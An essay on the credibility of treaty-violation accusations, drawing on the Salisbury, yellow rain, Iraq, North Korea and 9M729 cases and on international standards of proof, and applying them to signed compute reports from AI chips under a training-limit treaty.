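
### The Salisbury poisoning, 2018

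On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and a police officer, Nick Bailey, in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal was a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Britain accused Russia and asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, to identify the poison independently.

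The OPCW had a team in Salisbury within three weeks. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), the team took blood from the three patients after checking their identity documents, and collected its own samples from contaminated places. It kept the samples under full chain of custody, meaning a record of who held each one, when, and how they protected it.

The team also asked for split samples, portions of the material British officials had already collected, so that a second laboratory could test the same material as the first. If the results differ, one laboratory has made a mistake or is lying, and if they agree, the first laboratory's chemical analysis is probably sound. A split sample cannot show where the material came from, so the team also collected its own.

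The OPCW sent the material to four designated laboratories. These are national laboratories that have passed its proficiency tests, in which they must identify chemicals without being told what the samples contain. The OPCW publishes a list of them (OPCW, 2019). All four detected the agent, according to the UK government's April 2018 statement, *OPCW Executive Council meeting*. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification and noted the chemical's high purity.

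The published summary names neither the chemical nor the culprit. The chemical's name is in a classified report available to all member states, including Russia. Britain inferred from the agent's purity that a highly sophisticated laboratory had made it, which limits the possible sources but doesn't identify one. The link to Russia rested on other evidence, including British intelligence and, from September, the travel and camera records of two suspects.

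Russia denied involvement. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found a different substance, the incapacitating agent BZ. The OPCW replied that a BZ ingredient had been in a control sample, which its own laboratory had prepared to test the other laboratories' work. This answer was fairly effective because Russia had pointed to a real result and the OPCW could explain exactly how it came about.

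More than 20 countries had expelled over 100 Russian diplomats by the end of March, before the OPCW reported on 12 April, so those governments acted on what Britain had told them rather than on the laboratories' results. The OPCW's report then made it hard for anyone to keep disputing what the poison was. A second poisoning nearby that summer, which killed Dawn Sturgess, added to the evidence. The OPCW (2018) found the same chemical in that case, at a concentration of 97 to 98 per cent, and Britain asked the OPCW to share the report with every member state (OPCW, *Salisbury incident*). In November 2019 the members, again including Russia, agreed to add this family of agents to the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals.

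### Yellow rain, from 1981

The American "yellow rain" charge also rested on samples, but no independent party had collected them. In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi, to its allies in Vietnam and Laos. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) lists the evidence, which included secret intelligence, statements by defectors, and the accounts of refugees, many of them Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA had armed against the communists. The refugees described aircraft spraying a yellow liquid that made people bleed and die. Some handed over leaves and bark with yellow spots.

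No Western observer had witnessed an attack. Refugees either carried the samples out themselves, on a walk that took two weeks according to Tucker, or got them from others. Laboratories working for the US government, and one working for ABC News, reported finding the toxins.

Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, explain how the yellow rain accusation was discredited. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. Government laboratories in Australia, Canada, France and Sweden found the same, as did the US Army's. Investigators eventually examined at least 100 samples, all of them mainly pollen.

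American officials responded by suggesting that the Soviets had added commercially collected pollen to the weapon to keep the toxins in victims' lungs. Sharon Watson, a military intelligence analyst, called it a "clever, clever mixture". This theory could be tested because pollen from a factory should be much the same in every spot. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that no two spots had the same mixture, even on one leaf, and that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia.

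Thomas Seeley, a zoologist at Yale, recognised the description as bee droppings. In March 1984 he, Meselson and a Thai bee expert watched wild honeybees near Chiang Mai drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. The bees flew so high that people could hardly see them. An American government team saw similar showers a month later. Some refugees who were shown bee droppings on leaves said they were the poison.

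Meselson and Robinson took part in the dispute over yellow rain, and Tucker, writing seven years before them, still called it a "persisting mystery". He notes, among other things, that the reported symptoms resembled those the toxins cause. But if the refugees' best physical evidence was bee droppings, the rest of their accounts is hard to rely on. The method also had an obvious weakness, because Watson, who had proposed the toxin theory, ran the scientific side of the programme that sent blood and tissue samples to contractor laboratories.

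The Soviet Union denied the charge. The United Nations had already voted, by 78 to 17 with 36 abstentions, to investigate chemical warfare in the region, but its experts could not prove the allegations, and no collective action against the Soviet Union followed. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) notes that Washington was still repeating the accusation in its 1987 report on Soviet compliance. *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia* (2021), by ADST, an American association that records diplomats' recollections, says the United States has never withdrawn the accusation.

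### Iraq, 2003

On 5 February 2003 another Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and relayed what defectors had said. Iraq denied having such weapons. This time UN inspectors were already in the country and could check. Nine days later Blix, who by then ran the inspections for chemical and biological weapons, told the Council that the munitions movements in one set of Powell's pictures could as easily have been routine.

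The clearest test was the claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, which President Bush made in January, citing the British government. Powell left it out, but in February the IAEA received the documents behind it, which seemed to record a sale by Niger. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), an internal note, says that a foreign government had supplied the documents and that the United States had voiced concern about their truthfulness when it passed them on.

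Voice of America reported that the IAEA compared the format, contents and signatures of the documents with letters from Niger's government, a check that needed no special equipment. Independent experts also examined the documents, as Warrick (2003) noted in *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake*. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, told the Council that the documents were "not authentic". Four days later the CIA wrote that it did not dispute this conclusion.

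ElBaradei also rejected the American claim that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. According to The Independent, he said that extensive investigation had shown the tubes did not suit that purpose. The Irish Times' *US, British claims relied on fake documents, ElBaradei tells UN* quotes his wider conclusion that three months of inspections had produced "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

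Most of the Council remained unpersuaded, and the United States and Britain gave up seeking a resolution to authorise force. They invaded without one on 20 March, with a few allies, and afterwards found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Of the five accusations, this one had some of the worst evidence and the largest consequences.

### Russia's 9M729 missile, 2014 to 2019

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing one. It did not publicly name the missile until November 2017 or explain the breach in detail until a year later.

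Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, gave that explanation in his office's *Daniel Coats on Russia's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty Violation*. The treaty let Russia test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then flew it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Neither flight alone proved a violation. An accuser had to show that both flights used the same type of missile, presumably with intelligence from sources Washington wanted to protect. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that this complication partly explains why the Obama administration never released decisive proof.

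The United States privately gave Russia details that, according to the U.S. State Department (2018), included the Russian designator for the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. Russia could check these details, but other governments could not. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so no inspector could measure a missile or watch a flight. The treaty's commission for disputes met in November 2016 and December 2017, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the first meeting made no progress.

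Russia repeatedly denied breaking the treaty. In November 2018 a deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, publicly acknowledged for the first time that the missile existed and that Russia had tested it, but said it complied with the treaty. According to The Drive's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018), Russia also accused Washington of inventing the charge to learn about Russian missiles. In January 2019 Russia showed a launcher and a missile container to foreign military officers and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres, but they could not confirm the range by looking at a container.

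*Standoff Over INF Treaty Enters New Phase* (Eckel, 2018) reported that the United States released the details of its accusation while trying to win over its European allies. In December 2018, NATO's foreign ministers declared that Russia's 9M729 missile violated the treaty. The United States left the following August, the treaty ended, and Russia kept its missiles.

### What the five cases have in common

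| Case | What somebody measured | Who collected and held it | Could others repeat the analysis? | Reply of the accused | Who believed it, and what followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992–93 | Age and composition of plutonium and waste; later, satellite pictures | IAEA inspectors took the samples; the United States supplied the pictures | Yes for the samples, at several IAEA-linked laboratories | Technical explanations, then refusal of access | The IAEA Board; a weak Security Council call, then a deal |
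| Salisbury, 2018 | Identity and purity of a nerve agent | OPCW team, plus splits of British samples | Yes, at designated laboratories | Denial, and a rival account of one laboratory's result | Britain's allies, before the OPCW reported; expulsions, later new controls |
| Yellow rain, from 1981 | Toxins, and later pollen, in spots on leaves | Refugees and fighters, then US officials | Yes, and repetition undid the charge | Flat denial | Few outside the US government; no collective action |
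| Iraq, 2003 | Papers, tubes, photographs and intercepts | US and other intelligence services | Yes for the Niger papers, which failed | Denial | A minority of the Council; invasion without its authorisation |
| 9M729, 2014–19 | Missile flights, with the same missile in both kinds of test | US intelligence | Not from public evidence | Denial; later admitted the missile but not the breach | NATO allies; the United States left the treaty |

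The accusations over North Korea and Salisbury have the strongest records, and in both cases an international body collected samples itself. That rules out one of the easiest replies, that the accuser made the evidence up. But British police controlled the Salisbury sites before the OPCW arrived, so someone determined to believe in a British plot could still say they had planted the poison. A daily log on a chipmaker's server is more like the refugees' leaves. It may be genuine, but the people who have to be convinced did not see where it came from. To collect their own sample, inspectors would have to choose the chip and query it themselves.

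Testing by several laboratories is more useful for catching errors before a state makes an accusation than for persuading others that the accusation is true. In the yellow rain affair, each new laboratory's results weakened the American accusation, and the governments whose scientists found the pollen were mostly friends of the United States. If the United States had asked five allies to examine the samples under a microscope before Haig spoke, his speech would probably have been different.

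Extra laboratories are also most valuable when they check evidence that the accused state would have had to forge separately. Copying a chip's signed report is easier than splitting a soil sample, since every copy is perfect, and fifty countries could verify the same signature in an afternoon. But if the inspected state has stolen the signing key, all fifty will confirm the forgery. Four laboratories would likewise all detect a nerve agent that had been planted.

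The North Korean case was easier to prove than the others because North Korea had made a detailed declaration. It had named a quantity, a year and a number of runs, and had supplied both the plutonium and the waste. The IAEA could see that these were inconsistent without knowing the truth about the programme. When North Korea tried to fix one discrepancy, it had to change its story about something else and then produce records to support the change. This is an argument for detailed chip declarations, with serial numbers, sites and dates, because evidence could contradict very little in a declaration of only "about 50,000 chips for civilian use".

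It also mattered whether the accusation was specific enough for others to test. The claim that two places at Yongbyon held nuclear waste could be tested by digging, and North Korea's refusal to allow it became a violation in itself. The Niger papers were just as easy to test, and they failed the test. Specific claims are therefore risky for the accuser, and I think most governments would rather take that risk in private. This may be why Washington gave Moscow the coordinates of the missile tests and told the public very little.

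Secret intelligence worked best as a supplement to inspectors' own evidence. At Yongbyon, the inspectors' samples gave them a reason to look further, and American pictures then showed them where. In Iraq, the intelligence came first, and the inspectors who followed it up kept finding less than it had indicated. Export investigators also prefer to use intelligence as a supplement.

The bodies that others believed also made narrow claims. The OPCW identified a chemical and left blame to governments. The IAEA's Board found that the agency had been refused access and so could not carry out its verification. Haig, however, made one accusation that covered the poison, its supplier and its users, so he had no narrower claim left to defend when the yellow spots turned out to be droppings.

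### Belief without a confession

None of these accused governments ever confessed. Iraq was innocent of at least the central charge, and the Soviet Union probably was too. But Russia still denies the Salisbury poisoning and the missile breach, and North Korea answered the IAEA's laboratory results by calling the matter political. A United Nations document quotes its atomic energy minister calling this "a confirmed fact" in September 1993.

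The missile case is the strongest counterexample to the idea that good evidence produces admissions. Russia knew its own test history, so it could tell from the details Washington shared privately that the Americans knew it too. The allies were convinced, but Russia then admitted only that the missile existed, which had become pointless to deny, and kept disputing its range, which outsiders could not measure. It lost little by denying the violation, whereas an admission would have obliged it to destroy the missiles.

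In 1983 the United States detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 it admitted the violation, and it later dismantled the radar. The building had been visible from space throughout, which suggests that the admission came more from a change in the government than from new evidence. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with Washington and had less use for the radar.

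A treaty body that waits for the accused state to agree gives that state a veto. Realistically, the body has to persuade third states and the sceptics at home who will have to pay for a response. But persuading third states does not by itself end a violation. NATO members agreed that Russia's 9M729 missile violated the INF Treaty, and Russia still did not remove the missiles. North Korea froze its reactor without admitting anything, but the deal left the disputed plutonium unexplained. In Fischer's reading, Washington decided it could accept not knowing how much plutonium existed, as long as no more was made.

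Governments seem to give a friendly accuser a hearing and some benefit of the doubt, but bad evidence can lose the accuser both. The more cynical explanation, that governments believe their friends, fits the expulsions after Salisbury and NATO's decision on the missile well. It fits Iraq badly, since France and Germany, two of America's main allies, opposed the war. It also fails to explain why British, Canadian and Australian government scientists undermined the yellow rain charge.

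### How much five cases can show

Five cases are too few to establish a general rule, and these are famous, well-documented disputes rather than a random sample. They include both successes and failures, but a list like this would always leave out cases where one state complained privately and the accused state quietly fixed the problem.

The North Korea and Salisbury cases both involved inspectors' own samples, more than one laboratory, a physical substance and an international body, so nobody can say which of these led others to believe the accusations. It is also hard to separate the effect of the evidence from whether the accusation was true. The yellow rain charge and the uranium papers may have failed simply because they were wrong, and true accusations tend to have better evidence. The missile case is the only one of the five in which a charge that was probably true had little public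 evidence behind it, and it still convinced the accuser's allies.

More cases would help a little, but there are few to study. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) applied the same 12 questions to four disputes: Krasnoyarsk, Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty, and again Iraq and North Korea. None of the disputes depended on evidence from a device that sits in the accused state's building and signs its own reports, so applying lessons from plutonium to chips is reasoning by analogy.

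In these cases, an accusation was fragile when the accuser relied on evidence whose origin nobody else could confirm, or did not let outsiders test the evidence before going public. This was true even when the accuser was powerful and sincere. Avoiding those mistakes does not guarantee belief, but the effort is small compared with the damage from a discredited accusation. Avoiding them also takes preparation. The OPCW had its approved laboratories and handling rules before the Salisbury poisonings, and Russia, as a member, had accepted that system years before it had a reason to object to the result.

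## Setting the standard of proof before a dispute begins

Governments that agree on samples and laboratories before a dispute can also agree on how sure they must be before calling something a violation. Otherwise, they will have to argue about it during the first dispute, when each government already knows which answer would help its allies.

How much proof an accuser needs depends on what it alleges. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications), and a state has declared 100,000 GPUs at eight sites. Then 400 GPUs at one site stop responding, and its government refuses to let inspectors in. An accuser could make at least four charges.

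### Four possible charges

If the accuser claims that the chips are not where the state declared them, it needs evidence about their location, such as an inspector finding empty racks at the declared site. A server abroad can also provide this evidence if one of the missing chips replies too quickly to be at its declared site. A missing reply alone is weak evidence.

A claim that the state broke the training limit is much harder to prove, and the missing chips may be only weak evidence for it. An H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a large training run, so 400 of them would need about 20 years to reach 10^26 operations, while 20,000 would need about five months. The accuser would have to show that far more chips were missing, or find evidence of the run itself, such as the finished model, electricity records or testimony from an engineer who worked on it.

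The accuser may also have to show that the state, rather than a smuggler, is responsible. If a warehouse manager sold the 400 chips to a foreign buyer, the declaration is false, but the government may not have known about the sale. Measuring chips does little to show who was responsible. As in an export prosecution, investigators need messages, payment records and witnesses.

The easiest charge is that the state broke a duty to report, because the accuser can prove it without knowing where the chips are.

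Criminal prosecutors face a similar choice. Giorgio Gaja, a judge at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, wrote in *Separate opinion of Judge Gaja* that some crimes overlap with genocide and are generally easier to prove. He added that the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal had sometimes not charged genocide for this reason.

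### How sure international bodies have to be

The ICJ has no single standard of proof, but it requires more certainty for graver charges. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain alleged that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's help. In its 1949 judgment the Court held that such a serious charge required more certainty than Britain's evidence provided.

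Britain also argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever had laid them, and the Court agreed. Because a state in sole control of a territory can keep direct proof out of other states' reach, the Court allowed the accuser to rely on indirect evidence, as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had watched the channel closely, and the Court's own experts concluded that lookouts on the coast would have noticed anyone laying mines. The Court held Albania responsible because it had not warned the ships, but said that control of the territory did not in itself shift the burden of proof to Albania.

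The same reasoning could help the accuser in a dispute over chips. If 400 heavy servers left a guarded government data centre, that government would struggle to claim it had not noticed.

The Nicaragua case of 1986 shows how hard it can be to hold a state responsible for what a private group does. The United States had armed, trained and paid the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own acts, which included mining Nicaraguan harbours, but not for the contras' abuses, because the evidence did not show that Washington had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. Under this test, a government that gave a smuggling company cheap loans and electricity would probably not be responsible for the smuggling. Treaty drafters could choose a stricter rule that makes each state responsible for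 every chip on its territory.

The ICJ (2007) ruled on Bosnia's claim that Serbia had committed genocide during the war of the 1990s. It required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, and the same standard of proof for attributing the acts to Serbia. The court found that genocide had taken place at Srebrenica but, as Palassis (2017) recounts, did not find that Serbia had committed it. It did find that Serbia had violated its duties to prevent genocide and to cooperate with the war crimes tribunal.

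Serbia had argued that a state could be responsible for genocide only after a criminal court had convicted an individual. The Court disagreed, because leaders who still control the police and the courts could then protect the state by never putting anyone on trial. A chip treaty that waited for the inspected state to convict a smuggler would have the same weakness.

The Court also held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if somebody actually commits genocide. If courts read a treaty duty to prevent chip smuggling in the same way, the accuser would not have to prove who ordered the smuggling, but would still have to prove that it happened. Under a duty to report, the accuser would not have to prove either.

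The OPCW uses a lower standard. In 2018 its members created a team to identify who used chemical weapons in Syria. The team names a culprit when it has "reasonable grounds", which the OPCW (2020) defines as enough reliable information, consistent with the other information, for an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe that someone was involved. The OPCW compares this to the test for an arrest warrant at the International Criminal Court. The team was not allowed into Syria, but on this basis it blamed the Syrian air force for two sarin attacks and one chlorine attack in March 2017.

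The team can use a lower standard of proof than the ICJ for an equally grave charge because its conclusions have less effect. It has no authority to find that a state violated the treaty, and leaves that decision to the member governments. The team still needs substantial evidence. For its report on a chlorine attack in October 2016, it reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples, and examined whether somebody could have staged the attack (OPCW, 2026).

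The OPCW also interprets the Chemical Weapons Convention to mean that a state can be responsible for a chemical attack by private persons if it did not investigate or punish them. A chip treaty could apply the same rule to smuggling. The government in the example would then have to open an investigation, question the warehouse manager and share the results, and other states could judge whether the investigation was serious.

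### Making silence a breach

The IAEA's Board has gone furthest in treating a lack of cooperation as a violation, as it did when North Korea refused access in 1993 and more recently with Iran. Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at undeclared sites in Iran. The agency concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material at three sites, but could not tell whether Iran had used up the material, mixed it with declared stocks or kept it hidden.

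In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a resolution passed on 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran's many failures since 2019 to cooperate fully and on time constituted non-compliance. It also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. The Board did not find that Iran had diverted anything. An accuser who had to prove diversion would probably have needed to find the uranium, but the Board relied on a record of requests and inadequate answers. It did not say how sure its members had to be before voting for the resolution. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reported 19 votes in favour, three against and 11 abstentions.

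The Board then listed what Iran had to do, including giving credible explanations, saying where the material was and letting inspectors take samples. Iran therefore had to remove the doubt. Bosnia was less successful at the ICJ, where the judges declined to make Serbia hand over unredacted minutes of its Supreme Defence Council.

It makes sense to put this burden on the inspected state, because only the chips' operator has the job records, building and staff needed to show that no forbidden training took place. One surviving record may be enough to show that a chip did train a forbidden model, but ruling it out means accounting for all of the chip's time. For 400 chips over 30 days, that is 288,000 chip-hours.

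Baker and colleagues mention two ways to treat a refusal. Presuming that the state is breaking the main limit puts more pressure on cheats, but it also condemns an innocent state that refuses a visit to protect military secrets. Defining the refusal as a lesser breach is easier for other states to accept, but a cheating government may willingly accept a finding of that lesser breach, so the consequences have to increase the longer it refuses.

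Some innocent states can't prove their innocence. Iraq destroyed many of its chemical weapons in 1991 without keeping full records, and years later it could not show that they were gone. Iran now says it cannot admit inspectors to some sites because of American and Israeli bombing. Its ambassador called safe access "materially impossible", according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. A deputy foreign minister complained that the attackers had disrupted the inspections and then used the disruption as a pretext for a resolution. The complaint is fair for the sites bombed since June 2025, but it cannot excuse the failures since 2019 that the Board had already found.

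A chip treaty would need a list of acceptable excuses, such as earthquakes, and another way to prove compliance when one applies. Proving compliance this way is easier with chips than with bombed uranium stores, because a state can carry a dead chip out and show an inspector its serial number. The treaty would also need a waiting period so that ordinary faults do not count as breaches. It could define a breach as, say, 30 days without a reply, an adequate explanation or a visit.

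Formal findings can also reduce inspectors' access. After the Board passed another resolution in November 2025, Iran cancelled an agreement on how inspections would resume (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

### How distrust limits what a report can prove

When a third state reads that chips are missing, it has to consider that the report may be false because somebody forged it. Let *f* be that state's estimate of the probability that a forged report would appear if there had been no violation. The forger might have copied a signing key, deleted a chip's replies from a log, or had the maker disable the chip remotely.

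Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives:

odds of a violation after the report = odds before × (probability of the report if there was a violation ÷ probability of the report if there was none)

The numerator cannot exceed 1, and the denominator cannot be less than *f*, because a forged report would appear that often even without a violation. The report can therefore multiply the odds of a violation by at most 1/*f*. A state that starts with a 10 per cent belief in a violation has odds of 1 to 9. If *f* is 0.1, the odds rise to at most 10 to 9, or about 53 per cent. If *f* is 0.001, they rise to at most 1,000 to 9, or about 99 per cent. The table gives the highest belief that a single report can produce.

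| Belief before the report | *f* = 0.5 | *f* = 0.1 | *f* = 0.01 | *f* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

More accurate measurement cannot raise these limits. Suppose that *f* is 0.1 and that, when nobody interferes, the system misses 5 per cent of real violations and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of innocent cases. A report then raises a 10 per cent belief that a violation occurred to about 42 per cent. Cutting both error rates to 0.1 per cent would raise it to about 52 per cent, and a perfect instrument would add almost nothing more. If *f* were 0.001, the same cut in error rates would increase the belief after a report from 67 to 98 per cent. Improving accuracy is therefore worthwhile once outsiders think forgery is unlikely.

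*f* depends on who is judging, and on motives as well as technology. A state may think that Washington could easily forge a report but would rarely risk being caught. A friend of the accused may think forgery quite likely, especially if an American company made the chip. An honest accuser knows that it forged nothing, so for its own leaders *f* is close to zero. They may be 99 per cent sure and wonder why the same report leaves other governments only half convinced.

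One way to lower *f* is to make forgery require the cooperation of rivals. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss security processors that are attached to AI chips and sign statements other countries could check. They suggest that two rival blocs could each build one, and the device could lock unless both processors gave the same output. Other countries could trust the device as long as they did not expect the blocs to collude. A bloc that wanted to forge a signed statement against its rival would have to defeat the processor its rival had built. The design helps less with missing replies, because either processor could make the device lock.

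The drafters of a chip treaty could also make it a violation to forge a report, whether to hide a breach or to invent one. Similarly, the OPCW's legal reading is that anyone who stages a chemical attack with real chemical weapons has used chemical weapons and so violated the ban.

The limit also applies to reports that clear a state. If a third state thinks a violator could fake a clean report with probability *g*, a clean report can reduce that state's odds of a violation to no less than *g* times their previous value. If it had put the probability of a violation at 10 per cent, a clean report could lower that to about 1 per cent when *g* is 0.1, but only to just over 5 per cent when *g* is 0.5. An honest government that has to prove its innocence therefore also has a reason to want chips whose reports nobody, including itself, can fake.

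### Whether outsiders need to be convinced

Some would say that a treaty party does not need to convince third states of a violation, because a government that is sure its rival has cheated can leave the treaty, resume its own training runs or stop selling chips without anyone else's agreement. Game theory offers some support for this view. *Verification for International AI Governance* compares treaties to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Cooperation in such a game can last only if each player can detect the other's cheating, but the two-player version does not require either to prove it to anyone else. Aarne and Petrie similarly assume that countries can deter detectable attacks on their system by retaliating.

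Convincing outsiders also takes time and may expose secret sources. In 2025, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the day after the Board's finding, as Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) notes, without waiting for a Security Council vote.

One reason to convince outsiders is that some responses to a violation depend on them. An effective chip embargo needs the cooperation of Taiwan, where TSMC is based, and probably the Netherlands, where ASML is based. Security Council sanctions need nine votes and no veto. Sceptics at home also have to accept the consequences of leaving a treaty or starting a trade war. Outsiders can also correct mistakes, as the scientists who found pollen in the yellow rain samples did.

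The Iranian case gives some support to both sides. When the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, Russia and China voted in favour, and the Council went on to impose several rounds of sanctions. In September 2026 the Board reported Iran again by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China, which both have vetoes in the Council, voted against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the effort "an exercise in futility" in an AFP report published by Khaleej Times as *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

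The evidence had not become weaker, and everyone agreed that inspectors had not entered the bombed sites. But Russia and China argued that the referral had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. Agreement on the facts was evidently not enough to produce sanctions, which is a reason to doubt that better evidence would persuade every government.

But the attack on Iran also shows what can happen when states act alone on their own conclusions. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency, and a year later the Board noted, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), that inspectors still could not verify uranium that Iran had previously declared. Before the strikes, the IAEA had calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, and nobody outside Iran has since been able to confirm where it is. The strikes may have set back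 Iran's programme, but they left the IAEA knowing less about it. If a state bombed a suspected data centre, inspectors could likewise lose the logs and chips that might have shown whether a violation occurred.

Some third states do respond to an international body's account. Australia's mission to the UN in Vienna supported the June 2025 resolution, citing the Director General's report and calling the case "unequivocal". Australia is a close American ally and might have voted the same way without the report. The 11 states that abstained are more interesting, because a future accuser has to win over governments like these. Four more states voted for the referral in September 2026 than for the 2025 finding, but the Board's membership changes every year, so this may not mean that any government changed its mind.

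Drafters could avoid part of the disagreement by deciding which responses to a violation the treaty should support. If the only remedy is withdrawal, the accuser mainly has to convince itself and its own public, but if the treaty promises joint sanctions, it also has to convince the states that would have to impose them.

### The cost of a bar set too high

A high standard of proof protects innocent states, but also states that are good at hiding violations. Let *A* be the harm of finding a violation that did not happen and *B* the harm of missing a real one. If the probability of a violation is *p*, a finding does less expected harm than inaction when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*A*, that is, when *p* > *A*/(*A* + *B*). The right standard therefore depends on the consequences of the finding. The table uses invented ratios of harm and assumes a third state that initially puts the probability of a violation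 at 10 per cent.

| Response | Harm of a wrong response compared with wrongly doing nothing | Probability needed | Highest *f* at which one chip report could be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit the site | One quarter | 20% | 44% |
| Trade sanctions | Equal | 50% | 11% |
| Military attack | 19 times | 95% | 0.6% |

A state that thinks there is a 40 per cent chance the report is forged could still reasonably support an inspection visit. If the treaty required 95 per cent certainty before any action, the same state would block the visit, and inspectors would lose their best chance to find out whether the report was true.

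A finding can also come too late to prevent a violation. The OPCW published its report on the October 2016 attack in January 2026, more than nine years later, and its team got full access only from a new Syrian government. In the example, a state with 20,000 hidden chips would finish its forbidden training run in about five months. If a body took even one year to become certain, the model would already exist, and a finding against the state would not delete it.

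A party that is sure of its case but cannot meet the treaty's standard of proof will probably withdraw, because withdrawal is the one remedy that needs no proof. This may be worse for everyone than a modest finding based on imperfect evidence. Testifying on the INF Treaty in 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz conceded that there was no such thing as "absolute, 100 percent verification", but argued that several layers of procedures made the treaty verifiable enough.

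## What the chip must report and how both sides can trust it

Nvidia designed attestation to assure cloud customers that nobody had interfered with the computers they were renting. A report used in a dispute between states has to do more, because the government that holds the chip may itself interfere with it and will offer innocent explanations for whatever the report contains. A treaty can require chips to include fields in their reports that make the most likely of these explanations hard to believe.

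The treaty in the earlier example bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Every morning the inspecting body requests a report from chip 4711 on how much computing it has done since the day before. The report would need six fields.

| Field | Example from chip 4711 | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Serial number and public key, as listed in the treaty's register | The report came from another chip |
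| Software fingerprint | Hashes of the firmware and of the program that counts operations | The chip was running different software |
| Challenge number | A long random number drawn that morning | The report is an old recording |
| Time | 09:00:01, 31 days since the chip was last switched on, report number 212 | The chip was off, or sent no report that day |
| Measured quantity | 3.5 × 10^19 operations in 24 hours, give or take 3% | The discrepancy is measurement error |
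| Tamper flag | Housing unopened since installation | An outsider altered the chip |

The identity field is useful only if the inspected state signed the register when inspectors recorded the chip. Otherwise, the state can deny that it ever owned the chip.

The report's time field can't be relied on without the challenge number, because the chip's clock may be wrong and its owner may have set it. If the inspecting body draws the number at 09:00:00 and receives the signed report containing it at 09:00:02, the chip signed the report within those two seconds, whatever its clock showed. Proving this requires a record of both times that neither side can alter. If each side supplies half of the challenge, neither can later claim that the other prepared the answer in advance.

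Baker and colleagues suggest that a chip could number its reports and keep the count in storage that the owner cannot reset. A state that deleted report 212 would then leave a visible gap between 211 and 213. They also suggest a way to prove that a chip has stayed on. The inspecting body sends the chip a password at start-up, and the chip keeps it only in working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. If the chip can still return the password a month later, it has been on all month.

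The error range matters most when inspectors add up many chips. If each count is typically 3 per cent off in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel, and the total for 10,000 chips is off by only about 0.03 per cent (3 per cent divided by the square root of 10,000). But if a flaw in the counter's design makes every chip 3 per cent off in the same direction, the total is also 3 per cent off. An inspecting body that cannot exclude such a flaw should not treat a total of 1.02 × 10^26 as proof of a breach, though 1.10 × 10^26 would be well outside the error. Baker and colleagues propose checking a maker's performance claims by comparing new chips with known ones or, for greater precision, by examining the circuits.

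The tamper flag is the weakest field because it depends on the chip to detect its own damage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposed housing that would erase the chip's secrets when somebody breaks in. The chip could then no longer sign anything, so the inspecting body would receive no report rather than a false one.

### One signed exchange

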